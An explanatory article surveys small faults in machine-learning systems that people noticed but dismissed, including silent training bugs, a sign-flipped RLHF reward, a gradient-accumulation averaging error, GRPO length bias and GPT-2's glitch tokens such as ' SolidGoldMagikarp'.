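# Small glitches in machine-learning systems that were ignored and turned out to matter

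## What counts as an ignored glitch

A machine-learning system is a program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote out. Such systems sometimes show a small oddity that people notice, set aside, and later find to have mattered. In November 2025, OpenAI found that its chatbot ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of the model GPT-5.1, but thought the level was not especially alarming. The habit grew over the following months. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), staff did not trace it to one of the scores they used in training until a later model, GPT-5.5, had started training.

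A glitch is a small fault or oddity in a system's behaviour whose cause nobody understands when it first appears. An early signal is an observation of the glitch before its main consequence. The observer can be anyone, including a customer who complains or an outside researcher who mentions in a footnote that they can't explain it. A line in a log file that nobody opened does not count, because nobody observed the glitch.

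Discounting means setting an early signal aside. People may explain it away ("the user typed it wrong") or rank it low ("real, but there are forty bugs ahead of it"). They may also leave it without an owner, so that everyone who reads the message assumes another team is handling it. The last form is the hardest to document because nobody makes a decision.

Accident researchers have an older word, precursor, for something close to an early signal. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding Accident Precursors* defines it as a situation with "some, but not all, of the ingredients" of a worse one. Unlike an early signal, a precursor can exist without an observer, which matters when assigning blame. The preface to the same volume, *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), published the year after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, discusses why people did not recognise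 the events before such disasters as warnings. It points out that this question assumes they could and should have, an assumption that needs checking for each glitch.

### The four tests

A case counts as an ignored glitch only if it passes four tests, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. The fault looked small. The best evidence is a dated report from before the harm, describing the fault in the terms people then had for it. A recollection from afterwards is much weaker, since the writer already knows how things ended.
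2. Someone saw a sign of it in time. The record should name a reader of the report, or at least a team, who had it while there was still something to be done.
3. The sign was discounted. Here the evidence is a recorded reason: a ticket closed as "cannot reproduce", a note from a meeting, a later admission. Where the signal had no owner there may be no reason to find, and a run of unanswered messages has to serve.
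4. A documented consequence traces to the fault. Ideally someone removed the fault and the harm stopped, or put it back and the harm returned. That the harm came after the fault is not enough.

Suppose a postal service uses a model to read handwritten addresses. In March a sorting clerk files a ticket reporting that letters for a village with a hyphenated name sometimes go to the wrong depot. Her supervisor replies that the handwriting must be poor and closes the ticket. In September several hundred hospital appointment letters go to the wrong places. An engineer reruns the scans and finds that the model drops everything after a hyphen. After the fix, the same scans produce the right destinations. This case meets all the tests because the clerk filed a ticket, her supervisor read it and gave a reason for dismissing it, and the engineer's rerun linked the glitch to the misdirected letters.

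Real records are seldom so complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI capabilities and risks, describes public knowledge of how developers build, safeguard and test most advanced models as limited. Outsiders usually get a postmortem, an organisation's published account of what went wrong in an incident and why, and the organisation chooses what goes into it. The named reader and the recorded reason are most likely to be missing. A case without them may still be an ignored glitch, but nobody outside the organisation can show that it is.

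The postal story would not count as an ignored glitch if a fact or two were different. Suppose a new brand of ink goes on sale that the scanner's lamp bleaches out, and a thousand letters go astray on the first morning. The harm is real, but nobody could have foreseen it, so nobody ignored any warning.

Or suppose the team found before launch that the model reads one handwritten 7 in 300 as a 1, recorded the figure, and decided that redelivering those letters would cost less than keeping the old machines. When letters are then misdelivered at about that rate, the team may have judged badly, but it knowingly accepted the risk.

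If an update sends half the country's post to a single depot and staff stop the line within the hour, the failure doesn't count as an ignored glitch, because it is large and people noticed it at once.

Ignored glitches are most easily confused with accepted risks. Suppose a team has accepted that its system misreads some sevens. If the error rate doubles over a year and the team dismisses complaints because "we knew about the sevens", it is ignoring evidence it didn't have when it accepted the risk.

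### How developers train and test a language model

Most of the well-documented cases concern language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model goes through a huge amount of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token.

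The loss is a single number for how wrong the guesses were. The usual version is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th correct one. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the sum; at one in a hundred it adds 4.6. The training program then works out, for each of the model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it), which way a small change would lower the loss. This set of directions is the gradient. The program nudges all the weights accordingly and repeats the process for weeks or months.

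The loss measures how well the model fits the text it receives, so the loss still falls when that text is wrong or when the program skips part of it.

In post-training, developers make the model more useful by training it further on chosen examples, and then usually apply reinforcement learning. The model writes an output, a grader assigns it a reward, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program that checks a sum or runs some code, or another model, often one trained to predict which answers people prefer. The reward doesn't indicate why an output scored well, so anything that regularly accompanies a high score becomes more common, whether or not the designers intended it.

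Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, often helps them with hard problems. It consists of tokens like any other output, so training can shape it too.

An evaluation is a fixed test of a model's ability or behaviour. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides an evaluation into tasks, each with its own criteria for success. Developers run several trials of each task because a model's output varies between attempts. The graders may be programs, models or people. Some evaluations measure what a new model can do. Others, called regression tests, check that it can still do what the old one did, and a model that works properly should pass nearly all of them. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, then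 release the model and monitor what users report.

Random variation can hide small faults from such tests. If a model has an 80% chance of success on each of 500 tasks, its score will vary by about 1.8 percentage points (one standard deviation) between runs by chance, so a fault that lowers the score by a point or two looks like ordinary variation. Anthropic describes teams that had no evaluations when users started saying a product felt worse after a change. Those teams could not tell a real decline from noise and could only guess and check.

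### Why a fault can stay hidden

Ordinary software often stops when it goes wrong. A program that needs a number but receives a word raises an error that shows roughly where to look. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) that training a neural network (the layered kind of model that nearly all these systems use) "fails silently". A network with a mistake in its set-up will usually still train, but "silently work a bit worse".

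To get more training data, programmers often add mirror images of their pictures. If they forget to mirror the labels too, a picture labeled "left" keeps that label after it is flipped. Because this mistake follows a regular pattern, the network can learn to detect which pictures are flipped and reverse its answers for those, so it still works pretty well.

The same thing happens in systems already in use. *Rules of Machine Learning*, by Martin Zinkevich of Google, explains that when a table of input data stops updating, the system adjusts and its results gradually get worse. Google's app store, Play, once used a table that was six months out of date, and refreshing it raised the install rate by 2%. Zinkevich also advises that every column of input data in a large system have a known owner.

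Silent faults are also harder to recognise than crashes, because a person has to know what the right result would have been. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) notes that no general test of correctness exists for silent bugs in the software libraries underneath the models, because what counts as correct depends on the function, the data and the context.

The most recent figures come from *Plumbline*, an Amazon paper by Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026). They checked the training of five newly released language models on three software frameworks and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed a whole-run check. In one of these runs, the training program skipped the token that marks the end of a reply, so the model wasn't trained when to stop, but the loss still fell as usual.

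Another began when a framework loaded gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with the rows and columns of some of its weight tables swapped. The tables were square, so the swapped versions still fitted and nothing raised an error. The run started at a loss of 17.08, where a correct load gives 1.48. By the formula above, the model was typically giving the correct token a probability of about one in 26 million, far worse than blind guessing, when it should have been about 23%. The loss then fell, and the run passed because the check tested only whether training was stable, not the value of the loss. The first loss in the log was enough to reveal the problem to anyone who knew what value to expect, and Karpathy's list of precautions includes confirming that the loss starts where it should.

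Silent faults probably make up less than half of all faults in training generally, because Wen and colleagues were looking for silent ones, in code that few people had used yet. They cite a 2023 study of 1,000 repaired bugs in four frameworks, in which 24.3% gave wrong results without a crash. That figure may well be too low, because people don't repair bugs they haven't noticed. *torchtest2* (2026), a paper on a tool that checks models before training, covers 28 reported problems in the PyTorch library. Of these, 13 raised an error, nine were silent and six were questions rather than bugs. A tool that examines only the model could not catch six of the nine silent ones, including one in which the code shuffled the inputs and their labels separately.

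*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collects 88 silent training errors with known causes. About a third came from the users' own code and another third from the frameworks. The rest came from mathematical routines, hardware, compilers and other sources. The paper's main example is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights that Hugging Face trained on 384 processors over three and a half months in 2022. Most of the model was divided among the processors, but each processor kept its own copy of certain small layers, and these copies had to stay identical. A bug in the training software capped the size of the updates to these layers on the first processor only, so the copies diverged.

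Nothing crashed, and loss and accuracy looked normal. The drift went unnoticed for ten days, until developers found it while investigating a different error. They needed nine more days to merge the copies and limit the damage. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the copies raised its loss on test text by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

Michigan Engineering (2025), the news site of the university where Jiang and colleagues work, overstated the damage when it wrote that the bug had made the final models unusable. According to the paper, the developers caught it before the model went into service. BLOOM also doesn't pass all four tests. The consequence and its cause are documented, but the published account describes no one seeing the copies diverge and ignoring it. Comparing the copies would have exposed the fault early, but no one had thought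 to do it.

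## Sign and averaging errors in the training objective

The bug in BLOOM's training affected the step that changes the weights. Mistakes can also enter earlier, in the objective, which is the quantity that training minimises or maximises. In pre-training this is the loss, and in reinforcement learning it is the reward, usually with some extra terms. A wrong sign or divisor raises no error, because the program will optimise any number it receives. These mistakes differ from a reward that favours a verbal habit, because the scores themselves may all be correct.

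### A reward with its sign reversed

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's tests of a method that has since become common, training a language model on human preferences. The team had GPT-2, a model with 774 million weights, continue passages from books. In one task, the continuations were supposed to be positive and happy. Hired raters picked the best of four continuations at a time. The team used these choices to train a reward model, which scored continuations, and then used reinforcement learning to raise GPT-2's scores.

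Pursuing the score alone ruins the text. When the team tried this with an automatic judge of sentiment, the model wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The full objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the opening passage, y is the continuation and r is the reward model's score. The model in training gives the continuation a probability of π(y|x), the original model gives it ρ(y|x), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm, over everything the model in training might write, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

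KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

The sum runs over all possible continuations. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows when the new model often produces text that the original would rarely produce. Since the original mostly produces readable English, the penalty keeps the new model's text readable too. In the sentiment runs, the team adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at about 10.

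Both terms have a sign, so there are three ways to get the signs wrong. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model might write one of three texts: a cheerful sentence with a reward of 2, a sexually explicit sentence with a reward of −3, or a string of random words with a reward of 0. The logarithm is 10 for each sentence, which gives a penalty of 1, and 100 for the random words, which gives a penalty of 10.

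| Objective | Cheerful sentence | Explicit sentence | Random words | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reward − penalty (intended) | 1 | −4 | −10 | cheerful sentence |
| reward + penalty | 3 | −2 | 10 | random words |
| −reward + penalty | −1 | 4 | 10 | random words |
| −reward − penalty | −3 | 2 | −10 | explicit sentence |

With a plus sign, the penalty becomes an unbounded bonus for drifting away from English. Only the case in the last row produces fluent text of the kind raters like least.

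OpenAI got this result from a bug introduced during a code reorganisation. Ziegler and colleagues report that the bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Taken literally, this is the third row, which leads to gibberish. The outcome makes sense if the bug reversed the whole of R, penalty included, and then reversed the penalty again, restoring its proper sign. The paper doesn't print the faulty code, but OpenAI's announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), also says that the model was optimised for negative sentiment "while preserving natural language".

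The result was so extreme because the reward affects probabilities exponentially. Under the intended objective, the best possible model gives each text a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) e^(r/β), which is the original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. With the reward reversed, the factor becomes e^(−r/β). If β is 0.1, the probability of a text relative to one that scores a point higher is then e^10, or about 22,000, times what it was in the original model. An accurate reward model makes this worse, because it identifies the worst texts as reliably as the best.

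The instructions told raters to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, and not to choose it even if its attitude was positive. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage was. The researchers were asleep while it trained and noticed the problem only when training had finished. They proposed letting any rater stop a training run that was going wrong, just as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull the Andon cord to stop production.

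This is a poor example of an ignored glitch, because no one on the team saw the output while there was time to stop the run. The harm was one ruined run of an experimental model that OpenAI did not deploy.

Raters could use an Andon cord to stop a run only if they were reading its output. In some experiments, OpenAI sent them fresh samples throughout training, and their ratings typically came back in about 30 minutes. If the faulty run worked this way, the raters saw the explicit text as it appeared but could respond only with low ratings, which reinforced the text because the sign was reversed. There would then have been an early signal that no one was responsible for acting on, but neither account says how this run collected its ratings.

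### Gradient accumulation and the mean of means

Anyone who read that model's output would have known at once that something was wrong. Averaging errors are much harder to notice, and one stayed in widely used training software for years after users first reported it.

A training program usually computes each update from a batch of many texts. Large batches need more memory than many processors have, so programmers use gradient accumulation. The program processes the batch in smaller pieces, adds up their gradients and changes the weights once at the end. The result should be the same as processing the whole batch at once.

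The result is the same only if the program divides the total loss by the total number of tokens. If one piece has 2 tokens and a total loss of 4, and another has 8 tokens and a total loss of 8, the mean loss per token is 12/10, or 1.2. The usual code instead computed the mean for each piece, 2 and 1, and averaged those to get 1.5.

The averaging error does its damage mainly through the gradient, which is weighted the same way as the loss. Each of the ten tokens should count for a tenth of the update. Under the mean of means, a token in the short piece counts for a quarter and a token in the long piece for a sixteenth, so each token in the short piece has four times as much weight in the update as one in the long piece.

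If all the pieces have the same number of tokens, the two calculations agree. They also agree in ordinary image classification, where each picture counts once and the pieces are normally the same size. This probably helped spread the belief that accumulation is always exact.

The error became widely known in October 2024. The writer Benjamin Marie had noticed that training with accumulation gave a higher loss than training on full batches. Daniel and Michael (2024), whose company Unsloth makes software for training language models, investigated in *Bugs in LLM Training*. They kept the batch at 16 texts and found that the loss rose with the number of pieces they split it into.

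More precise arithmetic did not remove the gap, which counted against the popular theory that it came from rounding errors in adding up many small numbers. When Daniel and Michael removed the division, the loss curves matched, so the division had to be the cause.

They also gave a proof that the error always makes the loss too high. The proof assumes that every text has the same total loss regardless of length, so shorter texts have a higher loss per token. Without that assumption, the loss can be too low. If the 2-token piece had a total loss of 1 and the 8-token piece had a total loss of 11, the true mean would still be 1.2, but the mean of means would be 0.94.

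#### The earlier reports

Daniel and Michael credit a user called Zhaofeng with discovering the problem in 2021 but don't explain why that report changed nothing. In a Reddit post six days later, Daniel Han, writing as danielhanchen (2024), pointed to a "common misconception" that accumulation was equivalent to training on the full batch.

Undated forum threads show this belief in practice. In *Gradient accumulation averages over gradient*, on the Hugging Face forum, a user who had studied the code for a day and a half asked whether the averaging was plain wrong. Someone replied that it was the natural extension of how the loss is normally computed. The user thanked them and asked whether the remaining differences came from two other parts of the network that behave differently in training.

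In *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, another user training a model to caption images reported a first loss of 4.0953 with 4 pieces and 4.0978 with 16. The difference was 0.06%, small enough for most people to overlook. This user had already switched off the sources of randomness and eventually worked out that texts of different lengths were the cause. The next reply in the thread recommended further settings for removing randomness.

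Between the 2021 report and the 2024 fix, a user opened an issue about Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library of models and training code. The issue, *Sum loss instead of mean loss should be used*, is the fullest record of people setting the problem aside. It gave an example with two texts of 11 and 101 tokens. Only 10 and 100 of those tokens count, because a model can't be trained to predict the first token of a text. When the program handles the texts separately, each token in the short text gets ten times the gradient of a token in the long one.

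The first reply agreed that the description was correct. The discussion then produced several reasons for leaving the code alone:

- Each model's own code computed the loss, and that code saw only one piece of the batch at a time.
- Switching every model from a mean to a sum would be "a big breaking change", because it would alter results for everyone whose programs relied on the old behaviour.
- The change was unlikely to make a big difference.
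- Users who disliked the built-in loss could compute their own.
- The library already had automatic tests to confirm that accumulation and full batches gave the same results.

The worry about breaking other people's programs was reasonable, but no one in the thread measured the effect, so its expected size was a guess. The tests were weaker evidence than they seemed, because such a test passes despite the fault if all its texts are the same length. Another user later wrote that accumulation had given much worse results than a large batch and called the problem critical. A bot then marked the issue as stale for inactivity.

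#### The fix and the size of the effect

Hugging Face merged a fix on October 17, 2024, two days after Unsloth's post. The fix avoided the breaking change by having the training program count the tokens in all the pieces beforehand and pass that number to the code that computes the loss. This approach didn't depend on any discovery made in 2024, and the error seems to have gone unfixed until then for lack of publicity.

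The effect on trained models is less certain. Daniel and Michael trained LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adapt a model with little compute, and measured how far the results were from an adapter trained on full batches. The distance grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as they split each batch into more pieces, and the corrected code cut the error by more than a factor of ten. This shows that the mistake affected the weights, but the distance between weights doesn't measure how much worse the model's answers are.

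Han and the Hugging Face developer who wrote part of the fix disagreed on that question. Han wrote on Reddit that the error significantly harmed LoRA training on a collection of Wikipedia text, and that the problem was much worse than he had first thought. The developer, muellerzr (2024), compared runs before and after the fix and reported that training all of a model's weights did not seem to be affected, at least when the program padded the texts. He added that things were "not as bad as they may seem". Both could be right, since they tested different kinds of training. Neither named a released model that the error had damaged.

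Some people doubted that it was an error. In a Hacker News discussion with the same title as Unsloth's post, *Bugs in LLM Training*, one user called the old behaviour a feature because it gave every example equal weight, whereas the fix gives every token equal weight. Han replied that full-batch training already weights tokens equally and the fix only makes accumulation match it.

His reply is convincing because nobody would deliberately choose the old code's weighting. It gave examples equal weight only when each piece contained a single text. Otherwise it gave pieces equal weight, so a sentence's influence depended on which other texts shared its piece and on how much memory the user's processor had.

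This case shows more clearly than most that a glitch was ignored. The fault looked small, and people responsible for the code read a correct description of it and recorded their reasons for doing nothing. The evidence that it mattered is weaker, because the measured harm is modest and disputed.

Large training runs split each batch among several processors as well as into successive pieces. After the fix, the user sbwww pointed out in *Add DDP token averaging for equivalent non-parallel training* that the program still took a mean of means across processors, and linked to code in an older library, fairseq, that appeared to handle this correctly.

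In May 2026 the library's developers corrected the token count itself, in a Transformers change titled *Fix num_items_in_batch over-counting for causal LM losses*. According to Hugging Face's current documentation, the count now excludes the first token of each text, which the model never has to predict. Counting that token in an 11-token text makes the loss about 9% too low. This fault is milder than the original one because it shrinks the whole update but leaves the tokens' relative weights correct. A draft of the 2024 fix had excluded the first token, but when a reviewer asked whether this was valid for every kind of task, another contributor answered that it worked only for models that predict the next token.

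### Why GRPO punishes long wrong answers lightly

A similar division caused trouble in the reinforcement learning of reasoning models, where the symptom looked like good news. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek presented R1-Zero, a model that it had made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model. The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the grader gives each one a reward, for instance 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The program then computes an advantage for each answer, a measure of how much better it did than the rest of its group:

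Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. Leaving out a cap that prevents very large updates, the objective is

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ Aᵢ sᵢₜ

where G is the number of answers in the group, Tᵢ is the number of tokens in answer i, and sᵢₜ is a token's probability under the model being updated divided by its probability before the update. Training makes J as large as possible, so it raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one.

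Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified the factor 1/Tᵢ as a source of bias. Suppose the model writes four answers, two right and two wrong. The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which makes the advantages +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. If one answer of each kind has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, the tokens get these weights (before the division by G, which is the same for all):

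| | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +0.01 per token | +0.001 per token |
| Wrong answer | −0.01 per token | −0.001 per token |

Each token in the long wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty that a token in the short wrong one receives, so training favors longer answers when the model is wrong. It favors shorter answers when the model is right, because their tokens receive a larger reward.

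Liu and colleagues also object to dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of eight answers with four right, the standard deviation is 0.5. With only one right, it is 0.33, so the same difference in reward counts for about one and a half times as much. Questions that are very easy or very hard for the model therefore have extra influence on its training.

#### How people read the growing answers

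Throughout R1-Zero's training, its answers grew longer and its performance improved. DeepSeek also reported an "aha moment", when the model began to reconsider what it had already written, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the company's reasoning models. Liu and colleagues note that people often took the growing length as a sign that the model was developing advanced abilities such as self-reflection. Several groups reproduced the growth in length in smaller models.

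Hard problems often need longer reasoning, so this interpretation was plausible. But the pre-trained model that R1-Zero started from already wrote things like "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did so more often, and Liu and colleagues found that these passages did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

Some of the groups that reproduced the growth had used an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), whose published formula does not divide by length. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source PPO programs and found that all of them divided by length anyway, a mismatch that predates GRPO. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pre-training, where texts fill a window of fixed length and dividing by that constant is harmless. In reinforcement learning, the length varies from answer to answer. The longer answers under PPO were therefore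 weaker evidence than they appeared, because the code for both methods contained the same division.

#### What the corrected method changed

The correction, which Liu and colleagues named Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes the division by the standard deviation and replaces the answer's length with a constant. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on competition mathematics problems, once with each method. At first, answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. When the reward began improving more slowly, answers kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics tests, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers and was about as accurate. Dr. GRPO also limited the growth in answer length in a second comparison, with a small Llama model.

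Removing the suspected term removed much of the effect, which is close to the best evidence for a cause. Some growth remained without the bias, so the old reading was partly right. The experiments don't establish how much of R1-Zero's own growth was an artefact. That model was hundreds of times larger, and Liu and colleagues claimed only that the bias may have contributed.

The signal was public, and everyone interested in the subject saw it. People took it for an achievement rather than a problem, so nobody complained. The documented harm is mainly computation wasted on long wrong answers.

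#### The later dispute

Later work mostly accepts the arithmetic but disagrees about how much it matters. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the effect on GRPO is "not very significant", because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance within each step. The paper finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related method that compares the probabilities of whole answers. It also predicts that the bias lengthens answers when the model mostly fails and shortens them when it mostly succeeds. A balance between right and wrong answers could keep the average length steady and still leave wrong answers too long. Consistent with this, *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers tended to be much longer than right ones when GRPO trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights. Harder questions could explain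 part of that gap, since they tend to produce longer answers and more mistakes.

The same division can also make outputs too short. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a model that lists the objects in crowded images. Early in training, short lists were more likely to earn a positive advantage, and the division reinforced each of their tokens more strongly, which pushed the model towards reporting fewer objects. The developers adopted Dr. GRPO's constant to prevent this.

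The choice of method seems to make little difference for some purposes. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only right answers with training on only wrong ones, then repeated the comparison with the corrected method in case the length bias had distorted it, and found the same trends.

*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct challenge, arguing that pooling all the tokens in a group, the approach it attributes to Dr. GRPO, has its own bias. If a group has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and the wrong ones are twice as long, then the wrong ones contribute twice as many tokens and have twice the weight in the update. Averaging within each answer first avoids this, but gives each token in a long answer less weight.

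They trained two Qwen models on two sets of mathematics problems, which gave four comparisons. At each run's best point, pooling the tokens was more accurate in three of the four, by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points. At the end of training, averaging within each answer was more accurate in three of the four, by 0.8 to 2.7 points. Their own compromise averages the tokens of right and wrong answers separately. It had the highest accuracy in only two comparisons at the best point and three at the end, although they describe its advantage as consistent.

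Part of this disagreement is about the word "bias". Liu and colleagues derive the gradient of the expected reward and show that it contains no division by an answer's length, so GRPO is biased as an estimate of that gradient. Huang and colleagues focus on the balance between right and wrong answers in a single update. An estimate can be correct on average and still be too erratic to train well. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a related tradeoff, in which Dr. GRPO has less bias but more variable gradients.

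Practical advice on length bias is still confused. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for people who train these models, attributes the bias to pooling tokens across answers and recommends averaging within each answer first. It also says that Dr. GRPO was designed to remove this bias. But averaging within each answer means dividing by its length, which is the step Dr. GRPO removed, so a reader who followed this advice would put that step back.

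## Tokens that a model has hardly seen

A few of a language model's tokens get almost no training, because developers fix the list of tokens before training and often derive it from text other than the training data.

The program that splits text into tokens is the tokeniser, and its list of possible tokens is the vocabulary. Most developers build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding (BPE):

1. The program starts with single bytes. An English letter takes up one byte.
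2. It goes through a sample of text and counts how often each pair of tokens occurs side by side.
3. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token and adds this to the vocabulary.
4. It counts again and keeps merging until the vocabulary reaches the planned size, which was 50,257 for GPT-2.

Common words get their own tokens this way, and the tokeniser spells out rare words in several pieces. But BPE counts how often a string occurs, not how many documents contain it. Suppose someone has posted 100,000 times on a forum, and their username appears above every post. Each pair of letters in the name occurs 100,000 times, so the program merges the name into a single token. If the developers later leave that forum out of the model's training text, the name stays in the vocabulary but the model never trains on it.

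A single document can add tokens to a model's vocabulary. The developers of StarCoder2, a model for computer code, published the text used to build its tokeniser. Using that text, Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced several Swiss German tokens to one file of solutions to a word game.

A token can also be rare in the model's training text when the tokeniser was trained on the same text, because BPE keeps shorter tokens in the vocabulary after merging them into longer ones. In GPT-2's vocabulary, " TheNitrome" is number 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is number 42,090. Wherever the full name occurs, the tokeniser uses the longer token, so the model rarely sees the shorter one.

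### What happens to the vector

A model represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. In the smallest GPT-2 the list has 768 numbers. When the model reads a token, it looks up this vector. If a token never occurs in the training text, reading the text does not change its vector from its random starting value. But many training programs apply weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. If each step multiplies them by 0.99997, an unused vector has 5% of its original length after 100,000 steps.

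Writing works differently. The model produces a vector h and gives each token i the score h · eᵢ, where eᵢ is that token's output vector. It then converts the scores into probabilities pᵢ. In the simplest form of training, whenever token i is not the correct one, its output vector changes by

Δeᵢ = −η pᵢ h

where η is the step size. A token that is never correct is pushed away from h every time. All such tokens get similar pushes, so their output vectors end up pointing in a similar direction, and the model learns to give them very low scores. It therefore has trouble both understanding the token and writing it.

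Some models, including GPT-2, use the same vectors for reading and writing tokens. *A mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp-like tokens* (2023) shows how this can make a token nearly impossible to write. Suppose one token's vector is (1, 0) and another's is (2, 0.1). If the model sets h to (1, 0) to write the first token, that token scores 1 and the second scores 2, so the model favors the wrong token. It could still write the first token by pointing h in an unusual direction, but it hasn't been trained to do so.

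### The discovery of SolidGoldMagikarp

In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, looking for a way to generate prompts that make a model give a chosen answer. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe sorting token vectors into clusters and looking up the token nearest the centre of each to see what the cluster was about. Many clusters contained related words, but the token nearest the centre was often one of the same few strange strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint".

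The vectors for these tokens were near the average of all 50,257 vectors. In a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that these vectors had barely moved from their starting values during training. However, being near the average was not a reliable sign of the fault, because in the largest GPT-2 the same tokens tended to be unusually far from it.

A web search turned up little about the strings, so the two asked ChatGPT. It treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute", and repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". They then asked an older OpenAI model, davinci-instruct-beta, to repeat every token in the vocabulary. It repeated most of them, but responded to some of the strange ones with evasions, other words or insults. One of its answers to " guiActiveUn" was "You are a banana."

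After a second round with ChatGPT, 374 problem tokens remained. Rumbelow and Watkins classed 241 of these as "merely confused" and the other 133 as "truly weird". The first group were mostly parts of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website".

Three open models were tested on 85 of the odd tokens, with ordinary words and random strings for comparison. Each prompt began with three examples of correct repetition.

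| Model | Odd tokens repeated | English words repeated | Nonsense strings repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The nonsense strings are a control for strange spelling. GPT-J repeated all of them, so strange spelling was not the problem. The tokeniser breaks such strings into pieces that were common in the model's training data.

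*SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023) traced many of the strings to their sources. SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan were the usernames of people on r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one post at a time. Ten tokens came from the space-flight game Kerbal Space Program, and others from the software behind a shop selling dresses. Three seem to come from a promotion in which the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins sponsored a dungeon in a Japanese mobile game.

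By February 14, nine days after the first post, OpenAI had changed ChatGPT so that it could handle the strings. *It Writes Scared* (2026), N'Diaye's sociological study of the discussion on the forum LessWrong, calls this a silent patch. The patch did not cover everything. In June 2023, Simon Willison reported in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that GPT-4 read this string as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The string probably came from the username davidjl123, whose owner had posted 163,477 times on r/counting.

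### Who had noticed before

People had already complained about GPT-2's tokeniser. In *bpe blues*, the blogger nostalgebraist described a different problem from tokens that lacked training: " farther" in the middle of a sentence is one token, but "Farther" at the start of a sentence is three.

A much closer observation came in December 2021, when a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was exploring GPT-2's vectors and found a dense cluster of strings from a mobile game, a wedding-dress shop and other web pages. The researcher guessed that these strings were common in the text used to build the tokeniser but not in the text used to train the model, which is now the standard explanation. GPT-3 could continue some of the strings sensibly, which seemed to count against this guess.

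The notes appeared online in 2022, and one reader replied with a correction to a formula. In February 2023, after ChatGPT's errors had become public, the researcher wrote that they had never checked how models behaved on such tokens, and that this was probably worth doing. By then, Twitter users were asking models to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp".

Nobody argued that the crowded spot was harmless, but nobody was responsible for investigating it either, so the early signal was set aside. Asking a chatbot a single question would have exposed the fault.

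### A systematic search

Rumbelow and Watkins found their tokens partly by luck. Land and Bartolo, at the AI company Cohere, developed a method for finding such tokens in any model with public weights and applied it to 24 models.

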